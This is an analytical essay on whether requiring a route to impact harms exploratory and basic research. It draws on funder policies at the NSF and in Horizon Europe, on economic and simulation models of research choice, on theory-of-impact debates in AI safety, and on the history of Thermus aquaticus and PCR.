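# How requiring a route to impact affects exploratory and basic research

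## What the requirement asks and what the objection claims

A route to impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a practical benefit. Many public funders ask scientists to describe one before awarding funding. People in AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, ask one another for a route from their research to lower risk from AI, which they call a theory of impact or theory of change.

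Scientists often resist the requirement. They complain that it deprives research of funding when nobody can predict its uses, and that some of the largest benefits of science came from such research. Defenders reply that taxpayers and donors have a right to know what they are paying for, and that a young field with an urgent problem needs direction. Both sides tend to use "basic", "exploratory" and "curiosity-driven" interchangeably, but the words describe different kinds of work, and requiring a route to impact affects each kind differently.

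### Basic, exploratory and curiosity-driven research

The usual definition of basic research comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the statistical manual governments use to measure their research spending. It defines basic research as work done primarily to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". The definition doesn't depend on how tightly the work is organised, and the manual counts an activity as research only if somebody has planned and budgeted for it. The search for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an extreme case of tightly organised basic research. Physicists had known since 1964 what particle they were looking for and spent decades designing a machine to find it, although they had no use for it in view.

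Exploratory research is work whose question or method is still open, but it can have a definite use in view. The general introduction to the 2026–27 work programme of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe*, the European Union's main research budget, describes "open topics", for which officials set the outcome they want and applicants choose the methods. A team that wants to remove a stubborn pollutant from farm soil, but does not yet know whether microbes, plants or chemistry will work, is doing exploratory research with a clear practical purpose.

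Curiosity-driven research is a different category, defined by how the researcher chooses the next step, which is by following what seems puzzling rather than a set target. Motives are hard to audit, so funders use proxies. In the *2026 budget allocations* of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, the budget line for curiosity-driven research includes block grants that English universities can spend as they see fit. Rathbone (2026), in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons*, objects on behalf of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a British advocacy group, that such grants are at best "non-Government directed". A university may well spend them on narrow practical tasks. UKRI's statement that curiosity-led work makes up more than half of its investment depends on counting these grants.

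The three properties often occur together, but not always. Stone (2026), writing as acting head of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, calls curiosity-driven work "more exploratory" and promises it short applications and quick decisions. But someone who catalogues every beetle in a valley out of love for beetles is driven by curiosity and still follows a fixed protocol.

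If asked for a route to impact, the particle physicists could offer an excellent plan but no eventual benefit, while the soil team could name a benefit but not the steps towards it. The researcher who follows puzzles could write down both, but might abandon them by spring. A middle category, which the OECD calls oriented basic research, has no specific use in view but is expected to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised problems. The OECD manual's example is research on some energy-saving technologies. Researchers doing this work can name the area where they expect benefits, but not a particular device or product. The requirement is much less harsh if evaluators accept this as a route to impact.

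### How funders ask

Impact can be assessed before the work (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Public pressure on science agencies was at first largely for ex post assessment. Holbrook (2010) recounts in *The Use of Societal Impacts Considerations in Grant Proposal Peer Review* that American governments from 1993 onwards pressed agencies to demonstrate results from what they had funded. Agencies in many countries responded by asking peer reviewers, the fellow scientists who judge applications, to consider the benefits of work not yet done. The demand for evidence of results thus became partly a demand for forecasts, and the objection is to the forecasts. Someone who thinks them worthless can still favour checking, ten years later, what the funded research achieved.

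The demand to describe a route to impact in advance varies in form and force. It may be a compulsory section of the application, as it was under the British research councils' former Pathways to Impact rule, or a criterion that reviewers score, with a pass mark. Outside formal schemes, it is often just a question from a donor or mentor ("how would this help?"). Sometimes nobody asks, because everyone in a field has learned that a project without an answer looks frivolous. An informal norm has no pass mark or appeals procedure, and it leaves few records, which makes its effects hard to measure.

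The NSF and the European Union's framework programmes (multi-year budgets, the latest of which is Horizon Europe) have built the demand into peer review in nearly opposite ways. The NSF had one review criterion in 1951 and eleven by 1974, according to a timeline in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). Since the mid-1990s it has had two, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. Applicants at first treated Broader Impacts casually. In the early 2000s the NSF began to return proposals unread if they did not address both criteria separately, as its notice *Broader Impacts Must Be Addressed in Project Summary and Project Description* warned.

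NSF's guidance page *Broader Impacts* tells applicants to state how their activities will contribute to at least one desirable outcome for society, and offers an open list of outcomes that runs from science teaching to national security. The contribution can come from the research itself or from activities alongside it. A mathematician can therefore satisfy the criterion with a summer school for teachers, without mentioning any use for the theorem. The NSF requires a benefit from the grant, which is a weaker requirement than a route from the findings to a benefit.

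European officials exert more control over how impact is judged. In *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts*, Holbrook and Frodeman trace the criteria through three framework programmes. The fifth (1998–2002) had five criteria, three of them about effects on society. Observers found the system too complicated, and it required "strategic" experts whom the Commission struggled to identify. The sixth merged the three societal criteria into one. The seventh limited that criterion to a list of expected impacts, which officials wrote into each call along with the weight reviewers had to give them. A proposal that scored below 3 out of 5 on impact was rejected regardless of its other scores.

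The present wording keeps this structure. According to the European Research Executive Agency's *Key to Success* (2026), slides for applicants, reviewers judge the "credibility of the pathways" to the outcomes and impacts that the work programme specifies. Applicants must normally attach a draft plan for spreading and exploiting the results, or the agency will not admit the proposal. From 2026 reviewers no longer judge the likely scale and significance of a project's contribution. This removes some guesswork, but applicants must still explain how their project could lead to outcomes and impacts that somebody else chose.

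Europe exempts one large funder, the European Research Council (ERC), which sits inside the same budget but judges proposals on scientific excellence alone. According to slides by the Latvian Council of Science on the ERC's 2027 competitions, assessors weigh how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is and how capable and creative the investigator is. The ERC's 2027 work programme (ERC, 2026) sets aside about €2.7 billion for its five main schemes, enough for roughly a thousand grants.

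Holbrook and Frodeman describe the contrast as a trade-off between autonomy and accountability. The NSF protects scientists' freedom to decide what counts as impact but gives up some accountability to policymakers, and the Commission does the reverse. US policy is now moving in two directions. The National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) propose renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits" and insist that everything the agency funds must benefit the American people. Nine months later, Stone promised investigator-driven competitions "without regard to practical application", alongside directed ones in which the agency sets the objective but never the method.

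### Why AI safety adopted the demand

AI safety has no single work programme and no common review form. Its money comes from philanthropists, AI companies and governments, and the demand for a theory of impact mostly takes the form of a question or a norm. The demand took hold in AI safety because, unlike in particle physics, the field's label is easy to claim. Almost any work that makes an AI system more reliable, more obedient or easier to understand can be called "safety", and the label brings grants, recruits and a good reputation. Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it does little or nothing to reduce risk. Some of the work may even add to the risk, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful and more powerful. This side effect is called a capabilities externality.

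Outsiders have trouble judging from results which research reduces danger. The harms that worry the field most lie in the future, so there is no record of averted disasters to check claims against, and assessing work afterwards, the obvious remedy for a bad forecast, is largely impossible. A theory of impact substitutes for that assessment by requiring the researcher to say which danger the work addresses and what would have to happen for the work to lessen it. A sceptic can then attack the weakest step. It is far from perfect as a filter, since a fluent writer can produce a plausible chain of steps for nearly anything, but it at least gives others a specific claim to dispute instead of only a label.

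The argument over this filter has centred on one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A researcher might look for the internal signals a language model relies on when it adds two numbers, then alter those signals and check whether the answer changes. Much of this work is oriented basic research in the OECD's sense, because researchers can say that understanding AI systems ought to help make them safe, but often cannot say which finding will help with what. Many of them also call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on its problems, methods and standards of success. The idea comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of immature science. Critics of the requirement see this lack of agreement as a reason to excuse the field from naming its steps. Defenders draw the opposite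 conclusion, arguing that researchers without internal standards have little except an outside goal by which to judge when their field has gone astray.

### The objection in three premises

People usually state the objection as one claim, that asking for a route to impact does damage. The claim rests on three premises, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. Many valuable payoffs of research cannot be named in advance.
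2. When funders or colleagues demand a named route, researchers propose less of the work that leads to such payoffs, funders support less of it, or scientists carry out less of it.
3. The loss exceeds what direction gains.

Familiar examples, such as the number theory that later made encryption possible, bear only on premise 1. The claim that nobody could have named encryption as the payoff is much weaker than the claim that nobody could have said anything useful about where payoffs were likely. Only the stronger claim is a problem for a funder who accepts broad answers. Holbrook and Frodeman note that reviewers also have to predict whether a project will succeed as science, and they found little evidence that reviewers do this any better than they predict benefits to society. They studied procedures, not outcomes, so the lack of evidence for a difference doesn't show that the two kinds of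 prediction are equally accurate. If reviewers are no better at predicting scientific success, that removes a reason for singling out impact forecasts, but it doesn't make those forecasts good.

Premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true in its strong form. In the example of the mathematician with the summer school, no one can foresee the theorem's eventual use, yet the application meets the rule and the theorem gets funded. Reviewers may also read the impact section and give it little weight. When the National Science Board surveyed NSF staff, 61 per cent said they put more weight on intellectual merit, 34 per cent weighed the two criteria equally and 5 per cent leaned towards broader impacts. A requirement given so little weight may waste some time without changing what science gets done. However, the survey covers only what staff say about their own judgement, and it leaves out scientists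 who saw the form and proposed something safer, or nothing at all. Under the European pass mark, by contrast, a weak impact section could be enough on its own to get a proposal rejected.

Premise 3 can fail even when the other two hold, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *n* be the number of exploratory projects that the requirement displaces, *E* the expected value of each, and *D* the expected value of each directed project that takes its place. Let *c* be the cost of writing and judging all the statements, and *g* the gain from projects that go ahead anyway and turn out better because their authors had to think about use. Then

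net loss = *n*(*E* − *D*) + *c* − *g*.

Premise 1 is that much of *E* comes from benefits missing from the application, and Premise 2 is that *n* is greater than zero. Neither premise includes the claim that *E* is greater than *D*.

In an invented example that ignores *c* and *g*, ten exploratory projects drop out, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a benefit worth 100, so *E* is 5. Ten directed projects replace them, each with an even chance of a benefit worth 8, so *D* is 4. The requirement reduces the total expected benefit by 10. But if half of the exploratory benefits would have arrived too late to matter, *E* falls to 2.5 and the requirement increases the total by 15, even though the payoffs are as unforeseeable as before and the same number of exploratory projects is lost. The simplest argument for the requirement in AI safety is that a discovery that takes thirty years to mature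 is worth little if dangerous systems may arrive within years.

The *E* in the formula applies to the projects that the requirement actually displaces, which need not resemble the famous successes or even the average exploratory project. They will be worse than average if the scientists with the best hunches also find it easiest to say where those hunches might lead, and better if the boldest ideas are the hardest to explain. The value also depends on what everyone else is funding, so the same rule could be harmless in one place and harmful in another. A European physicist who cannot write a credible pathway can try the ERC, but a young interpretability researcher whose few possible funders all ask for a theory of impact has no comparable alternative.

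## What models of research choice predict

The net loss from requiring a route to impact depends on *E*, the expected value of the exploratory projects that drop out. Evaluators have to estimate *E* before anyone has done the work. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how people choose between research projects, and these help explain where such estimates go wrong. The models can't show how large the errors are in practice, because the modellers pick the odds and payoffs themselves.

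### Exploring and exploiting

Most of the models involve a choice between what James March, who studied organisations, called exploration and exploitation in 1991. Exploitation means using a method whose results are familiar, while exploration means trying an unfamiliar one, which will probably waste some time but may turn out to be better.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, sets out a very small version of the problem, which economists call a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A researcher has two rounds of work and two methods. The old method succeeds with a known probability *p*. The new method has a lower expected chance of success at first, *m*, but if it succeeds once, the researcher will expect it to succeed with probability *s*, which is higher than *p*. Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds and going back to the old one if it fails.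 On average, this is at least as good as using the old method twice when

*m* ≥ *p* / (1 + *s* − *p*).

Suppose a laboratory's usual technique works half the time, and a new one is equally likely to work 80 per cent of the time or never. The new technique has a 40 per cent chance of working on the first try, so a reviewer who looked only at that try would prefer the old one. But the laboratory could try the new technique once, keep it if it works, and otherwise return to the old one. On average, this policy yields 0.4 successes in the first round and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 in the second, a total of 1.02, compared with 1 from using the old technique twice. Over ten rounds it yields about 6 successes against 5, because the laboratory can use what it learned in the nine later rounds. Manso notes that the case for exploring is also stronger in a team, where everyone can adopt one member's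 discovery.

This project can satisfy a route-to-impact rule. The researcher can write that the first round will show whether the technique works, and that the laboratory will adopt it if it does. Information is a benefit that applicants can name, and an evaluator who refuses to count it makes an avoidable mistake. But the objection to the rule is mainly about benefits that nobody has thought of yet, whereas here the researcher already knows both methods and what success would look like.

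### A rare payoff that reviewers can only partly credit

In an invented example, a reviewer may credit only the benefits an applicant can name. A project with a clear route to impact costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of yielding a benefit worth 3, so its expected return is 1.5. An exploratory project also costs 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of yielding 100, so its expected return is 2. Most of that 100 would come from uses that nobody can name yet. If the reviewer can credit only a tenth of it, the exploratory project scores 2 per cent of 10, or 0.2, and the reviewer rejects it.

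The reviewer in this example judges the science and the odds correctly, and errs only because of the rule about which benefits count. The error is large, because the reviewer would have to credit three-quarters of the exploratory project's payoff before the two projects tied. If that project's chance of success were below 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, it would return less than the routed project even with the full payoff counted, and rejecting it would be right, but nobody can tell those two chances apart by reading a proposal.

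Funders can also pay for a short pilot and stop most projects there, much as some interpretability researchers limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before reviewing it. If the pilot costs 0.2, one project in ten passes, and the funder spends the remaining 0.8 only on those that pass, the mean cost per project started is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. If every project that would eventually succeed passes the pilot, the expected benefit is still 2, and the return per unit spent rises to about 7.1. If only a fifth of them pass, the benefit falls to 0.4 and the return to about 1.4, slightly worse than the routed project.

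More generally, a pilot that passes a share *k* of the eventual successes returns 2*k*/0.28 per unit, so early review beats unscreened funding only if it passes more than 28 per cent of them. A pilot that passed one project in ten at random would pass 10 per cent of the successes and return 0.7, less than it cost. Reviewers therefore have to do nearly three times better than chance to match unscreened funding. That is easy in some fields, such as chemistry, where a researcher may know within a week that a reaction won't run. In mathematics, a strange idea that will eventually succeed can look as unpromising for years as one that won't.

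The arithmetic assumes that all benefits can be measured on one scale and arrive in time to matter, that projects succeed or fail independently, and that a project stopped at the pilot yields nothing. It also assumes that the funder cares only about the average. A large agency can reasonably do so, but a donor who backs ten exploratory projects has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. With 200 projects, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

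Measuring return per unit also assumes that there are always more exploratory projects of the same quality to fund with the savings. If there aren't, and the 0.72 saved on each project goes to routed projects instead, the pilot has to identify at least 46 per cent of eventual successes to be worthwhile. Finally, the calculation assumes that researchers would do the same work whether or not they expected an early review, which Manso's model gives a reason to doubt.

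### Why firms and narrow funders spend too little

Firms ignore benefits they can't sell, much as the reviewer in the example ignores benefits the application can't name. In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, used this to explain why markets underfund basic research. Society gains from more research as long as the extra benefits to everyone exceed the extra cost, but a firm stops earlier, when its own extra revenue no longer covers the cost. Much of the value of basic research lies in helping other people's research, often in industries unrelated to the firm's own and after a delay the firm may not survive. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that can't patent a finding has to keep it secret or share it with rivals. Nelson expected firms with a wide range of products to do more basic research than others, because a surprising result was more likely to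 be useful for one of their products.

A route-to-impact rule can put a public funder in the position of a firm with few products. If a health agency credits only health benefits, it will undervalue a finding whose main uses turn out to be in farming, even though the same taxpayers would benefit. This risk is greater in the European work programmes, where officials choose which impacts count, than at the NSF, which has an open list. Still, Nelson's argument was about how much research society should pay for and who should pay. It is a good reason for governments to fund work that firms won't, but not a reason to stop asking what the work is for.

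In the 1959 paper, Nelson also argued that loose goals made sense in basic research because scientists could change them when something unexpected turned up. His example was Louis Pasteur, who gave a fresh culture of chicken cholera to birds that had already recovered from a weak one. When the birds stayed healthy instead of dying as expected, Pasteur dropped his original question and tried to find out why. In such cases, requiring a route to impact at the start does little harm if the researcher may abandon it later, but much more if the grant depends on following it.

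Almost half a century later, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) thought that the early papers on the subject had not taken uncertainty seriously enough. Economists usually treat an uncertain project as a gamble with known odds. Nelson objects that in many real cases the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded", so they could hardly have given it a probability. The 2 per cent in the worked example would then have no basis for any single project. Nelson came to see technical progress as an evolutionary process, in which people with different hunches try different things and learn afterwards which ones succeed. On this view, funders should worry less about scoring each proposal accurately and more about whether the proposals they fund differ enough from one another.

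Even scientists whose rewards depend on being useful may be too cautious. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) builds on a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. If doctors know what a drug does at 10 and at 50 milligrams, they can make a fair guess about 30, but not about 100. People act on a guess only when they are sure enough of it. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much each finding improves people's decisions, but searching becomes harder the further they go from what is known. As a result, they do too little highly novel research, and knowledge grows in small steps.

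The scientists in this model do not have to describe a route to impact. The model rewards them for the direct practical value of each finding, measured perfectly, but not for the later research it makes possible. A funder who improved its impact forecasts but still counted only direct benefits would therefore not make them less cautious. It is less clear from the model how many projects a route-to-impact rule would displace. The rule could push cautious scientists further towards safe work, or it could have little effect because they were already proposing few distant projects.

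### Why exploration needs tolerance of failure

Manso mainly studies the case where one person pays for the work and another does it. The payer can't see which method the researcher uses, or whether the researcher is working at all, and can base pay only on successes and failures over the two rounds. For each method, Manso calculates the cheapest contract that gets the researcher to use it.

An ordinary bonus for success is enough if the payer wants the researcher to use the old method. To get the researcher to try the new one, the cheapest contract pays nothing for a success in the first round, because that bonus would tempt the researcher back to the old method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The contract instead rewards two successes in a row, and also a success that follows an early failure. Sometimes it pays for the early failure itself, depending on which outcome is the better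 sign that the researcher explored.

In the laboratory example, two successes in a row happen 32 per cent of the time with the new technique and 25 per cent with the old, a ratio of 1.28. An early failure happens 60 per cent of the time with the new and 50 per cent with the old, a ratio of 1.2. Two successes are the stronger evidence of exploration, so the payer should reward those. But if the new technique had a 45 per cent chance of being good, instead of 50, the ratio would be about 1.15 for two successes and 1.28 for an early failure. Paying for early failure would then be the cheaper way to draw a reluctant researcher away from the old technique. Manso calls exploration radical when early failure is the stronger evidence of it. Under a contract that pays for early failure, a researcher who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

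Paying for failure can also reward idleness, since people who do no work fail too. Manso's contract deals with this by adding a larger reward for later success. That would work poorly for the exploratory project in the worked example, where 98 in 100 honest attempts fail, so results alone hardly distinguish effort from idleness. But real funders can also read notes, visit laboratories and ask what a failed experiment ruled out. If researchers write down what they want to find out and how, funders can more easily forgive a failure, even if the researchers name no eventual benefit.

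Contract length also matters. A series of short contracts works well for the old method. For the new method, a series costs the payer more than a single long contract, and sometimes no series will work, because the payer can't promise that the second contract will reward risks the researcher took under the first. By this reasoning, annual renewal could discourage exploration even if nobody asked about impact.

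The threat of ending the project after an early failure discourages idleness, but it also pushes researchers towards methods that rarely fail early. This second effect matters more when the new method is much more burdensome for the researcher than the old one. In the worked example, if researchers know that nine projects in ten will stop at the pilot, some will choose projects that look good by the date of the review. The projects in the pilot are then safer on the whole, and the 2 per cent chance of 100 no longer describes them.

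Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, tested the idea in a laboratory task in which people had to choose between exploring and exploiting. Those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success innovated more and performed better than those on a standard bonus scheme, and they also did better than those on fixed wages. A laboratory task is very different from a research career, but a comparison of biomedical grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides evidence on the same question from working scientists.

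The result for fixed wages weakens the case for funders simply leaving scientists alone. Manso's contract allows for early failure but still rewards eventual success, which fits well with ex post assessment. The model has no equivalent of a route to impact, since both sides already agree on what counts as success. Nothing in the model implies that requiring a route from every applicant would discourage exploration if the funder still renewed the grants of people whose routes had failed.

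### Searching an unknown landscape

Researchers can also go wrong collectively, by crowding into the same few approaches. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates this on a 101 by 101 grid. Each square represents one approach to a topic, defined as a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The square's height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat part and can't see the whole grid. They learn about it by moving around and, in some versions, from traces left by others, which represent publications.

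Weisberg and Muldoon compared three types of scientist. Controls ignore everybody else and climb when they find rising ground. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited, and mavericks prefer squares that nobody has. Four hundred mavericks visited 90 per cent of the significant squares within 200 rounds, whereas 400 followers visited 17 per cent in 1,000. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share to 28 per cent. The mavericks' own discoveries seemed to explain only part of the rise, and they may also have shown the followers where to go. Weisberg and Muldoon supposed that mavericks cost more to support, since they can borrow less from others, and tentatively concluded that a few mavericks among many followers would be best.

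Much of this seemingly strong argument for protecting unconventional researchers from a rule that favours familiar routes depended on programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher, but the code also let them move to one of equal height, so a lone follower on flat ground would move back and forth between the same two squares for ever. Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and reran the simulation. The table gives the results for groups of ten.

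| Ten scientists of one type | Runs that found both peaks, Weisberg and Muldoon | Mean rounds needed | Runs that found both peaks, Alexander and colleagues | Mean rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks' large advantage disappeared. Their own figures also got worse, which the two errors don't explain. Their apparent influence on followers disappeared too. On their own, 100 followers covered 23 per cent of the significant squares, and those followers covered 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group did better overall only because the mavericks made discoveries of their own.

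Alexander and colleagues also doubted whether two smooth hills resemble any real field. They built a more rugged landscape in which the value of each belief depends on many others, so a change that helps one scientist may harm another. Copying other people's improvements sped up progress when those dependencies followed a regular pattern, but made no difference to how good the scientists' beliefs became when the dependencies were random. The best way to search therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows in advance. Mavericks would be at a disadvantage if published results were often wrong, because they would avoid promising areas that somebody had mistakenly reported as barren.

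Later work hasn't settled the matter. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed some of the original results to implausible modelling choices and built a different landscape model, in which a mixture of scientists brings benefits under some conditions. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports reproducing the original results in another programming language, but also finds that small changes to the scientists' rules affect the outcome. The reproduction is compatible with the errors that Alexander and colleagues found, because reproducing a program's output doesn't show that the program follows the rules its designers described.

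The landscape models don't include a funder who asks for routes. If a funder required every move to lead towards a known hill, all the scientists would stay where they started, because they begin on flat ground and can't see the hills. This result follows directly from the assumption that they have almost no foresight. Real scientists have theories, and as Nelson points out, a strong body of science enlarges the area in which people can see which paths look promising. The requirement should therefore do less harm in a field with good theory than in one where theory is still weak. The original model also makes research free and equally quick everywhere, which makes every kind of exploration look better than it should.

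Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, added a central funder to a landscape model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). On large landscapes, funding that included an explicitly random element led to the discovery of more of the significant results than selection by peer review did. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, so the result doesn't support using lotteries everywhere. A lottery helps because it needs no forecasts and can fund work in areas that no reviewer knows enough about to recommend. Funders can't use the simulation, or the models it builds on, to determine whether their own field is large and mostly unexplored.

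### Unpredictable projects and predictable classes

Even if evaluators can't tell which exploratory project will succeed, they may still know which classes of project do better on average. An oil company can't say which well will strike oil, but it may know that wells in one region do so more often than wells in another. Similarly, a funder might know that exploratory work has a better average return in materials science than elsewhere, or that in some field projects with a route to impact do better than exploratory ones. It could then divide its budget between classes and ask applicants only to show which class their project belongs to.

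Critics of the requirement also need this kind of knowledge, because their third premise, that the exploratory projects lost are worth more than the direction gained, is a claim about averages. Anyone who thinks the value of research is completely unpredictable has no grounds for saying that exploratory work is worth more than the projects that would replace it. In the worked example, the exploratory project is the better choice only given the assumed figures of 2 per cent and 100.

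Nelson offers some evidence that broad classes are informative. In 1959 he half believed that basic researchers were barely aware of practical uses, but studying the history of the transistor changed his mind. He now argues that most modern research is in fields, such as oncology and computer science, that exist largely to solve practical problems, even when the researchers want a deep understanding. In two surveys, heads of industrial research mostly named fields of this kind when asked which academic fields had contributed most to their successes. The surveys probably understate how much industry owes to more remote subjects, because an executive who benefits from computer science may not think to credit the mathematics behind it.

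This is a reason to accept the broad answers that oriented basic research can give rather than exempt applicants from the question altogether, because a funder can learn something about the likely benefits from an applicant's field.

However, even class averages are hard to measure when successes are rare. A funder might want to know whether its exploratory projects succeed 2 per cent of the time, which would make them better than the routed ones in the worked example, or 1.5 per cent, which would make them no better. After a thousand finished projects, it should expect 20 successes in the first case and 15 in the second. Luck typically moves such counts by about four in either direction, so the funder still couldn't be confident which case it was in. If a few successes are also far larger than the rest, the average depends mostly on whether the sample includes one of them. Mechanistic interpretability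 is too young to have such averages, so people who argue about its likely benefits have to rely heavily on the experience of older sciences.

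## What histories of discovery and innovation show

People who defend curiosity-driven research usually argue from history. Most tell the story of a single discovery, as the interpretability researcher David Bau does with Galileo. Funders and scientists have also worked more systematically, tracing finished inventions or medical treatments back to the research they depended on. In four of these histories, the share of that research classed as basic ranges from less than 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. The estimates differ mostly because the investigators looked back over different lengths of time and defined "basic" differently.

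### Kinds of serendipity

Serendipity means finding something valuable that was not the aim of the work, or achieving the aim by an unplanned path. The sociologist Robert Merton collected examples for decades. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2018) uses his archive to build a database of 118 examples and sorts them by whether the researchers had a target and what kind of problem the discovery solved.

In what Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity, people working on one problem solve another. In 1943 an explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas. Investigators trying to find out whether the enemy had bombed the soldiers noticed that their white blood cell counts were falling, which suggested a treatment for cancers that produce too many of these cells. In Mertonian serendipity, researchers solve the problem they set out to solve, but by accident. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand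 heat when he found a way to do it by letting a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

Other researchers have no target. Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another physicist's experiments when he noticed the strange glow that led him to X-rays, which doctors could use at once. Yaqub calls this Bushian serendipity, after Vannevar Bush, who argued for public funding of basic research in 1945. In Stephanian serendipity, named after the economist Paula Stephan, the finding answers a question nobody has asked yet, and it may be years before anyone needs it.

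A route-to-impact rule would have affected these people differently. Goodyear could have stated the intended benefit exactly and been wrong only about the method. The mustard gas investigators had a clear assignment, so a rule could have done harm only by stopping them from following up the blood counts. Röntgen could have written little about a route to impact. Yaqub therefore concludes that serendipity doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research. Many of the best stories are about people who had a practical aim and were free to change it.

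The examples are enough for a classification, but they can't show how common each type is. Merton suspected that many of the stories were exaggerated or apocryphal and wrote himself reminders to check them, but mostly could not confirm them. Yaqub required only that an example be plausible.

### The bacterium behind PCR

One of the best-documented cases is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Medical laboratories use it to detect infections, and police laboratories use it to identify people from traces of blood. PCR relies on an enzyme from a bacterium that a microbiologist found in a hot spring while studying something else.

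In the mid-1960s Thomas Brock of Indiana University began working on the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park with NSF funding. He wanted to study how microbes live in nature rather than in laboratory flasks, and he was not trying to develop a product. The channels that drain a hot spring are a convenient natural experiment, because the water cools steadily as it flows away and different organisms grow at different distances from the source.

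In 1966 Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, grew a new bacterium from one of the springs. They published a description in 1969 and named it *Thermus aquaticus*. It grew best at about 70°C and could grow at 79°C. Earlier researchers had usually looked for heat-loving bacteria at about 55°C and had missed it, although it wasn't rare. Brock and Freeze also found it in hot tap water, far from any spring. They deposited a sample in a public collection, where other laboratories could order it.

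Ten years after the discovery, Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela at the University of Cincinnati purified the enzyme that the bacterium uses to copy its DNA. It worked best at about 80°C. In 1983, Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of PCR. In PCR, heating the DNA to about 95°C separates its two strands. Cooling it lets short pieces of DNA, called primers, attach at either end of the stretch to be copied. An enzyme then builds a new partner for each strand. Every cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

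Cetus at first used an enzyme from a common gut bacterium, but the heating in each cycle destroyed it, so somebody had to keep adding more. Mullis suggested using an enzyme from a heat-loving organism, and colleagues at Cetus purified the one from *Thermus aquaticus*. That enzyme survived the heating, so a machine could run all the cycles unattended. Brock had supplied the organism and published what was known about it, but the people who saw this use for it, about 20 years later, had a practical problem to solve.

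In 1965, Brock could not have named PCR as a benefit of his research because nobody had thought of it. The closest precursor came in 1971, when Kjell Kleppe, Gobind Khorana and colleagues described a similar way of copying short pieces of DNA and noted that each round would need fresh enzyme. From then on, someone who knew both this work and Brock's could have seen the value of an enzyme that survived heating.

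A proposal could truthfully have given a vaguer answer earlier, that organisms living in very hot water might contain heat-resistant enzymes and that industry might want them. Manufacturers were already putting bacterial enzymes in washing powder in the 1960s, and heat tolerance was an obvious advantage. By 1970 Freeze and Brock had published work on a heat-stable enzyme from their bacterium. An evaluator who accepted oriented basic research could have funded the project on those grounds, while one who insisted on a particular product would have turned it down. However, a microbial ecologist may not have thought of enzymes at all before finding the bacterium.

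The case is therefore much better evidence that particular payoffs are unforeseeable than that nobody could have said anything useful about them. It also does not show how much would have been lost without Brock's research. PCR worked without the heat-stable enzyme, although it was laborious. By the mid-1980s Cetus had a strong reason to look for such an enzyme and could have sent somebody to collect bacteria from hot water. Other researchers later found suitable enzymes in other heat-loving microbes. Brock's curiosity-driven research probably made convenient PCR available some years earlier, which is a large benefit for such a widely used method, but much less than the whole value of PCR.

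### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

For every project like Brock's, there are many that satisfied somebody's curiosity but never had a practical use, and hardly anyone writes their history. Historians also neglect failed directed projects, so a list of famous successes doesn't show which kind of research succeeds more often.

Suppose a historian lists 20 major practical benefits of a country's research and finds that 15 came from curiosity-driven projects and five from directed ones. If the country had funded 10,000 curiosity-driven projects and 1,000 directed ones, the directed projects would have been more than three times as likely to succeed, at 0.5 per cent against 0.15 per cent. If it had funded 1,000 of each, the curiosity-driven projects would have been three times as likely to succeed. The historian's list would be the same in both cases. To decide where to put the next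 grant, a funder needs to know each kind of project's success rate and the size of its benefits, rather than its share of famous successes.

Storytellers also prefer surprises to accounts of scientists delivering what they promised in their funding applications, so the stories people repeat exaggerate how often benefits are unforeseen. People who retell these stories also tend to leave out intermediate contributors. Many versions of the PCR story mention Brock and Mullis but omit the Cincinnati group that purified the enzyme.

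Systematic histories reduce the bias towards surprises, because investigators choose an invention and then try to list all the important research behind it, however ordinary. But these histories still start from inventions that worked.
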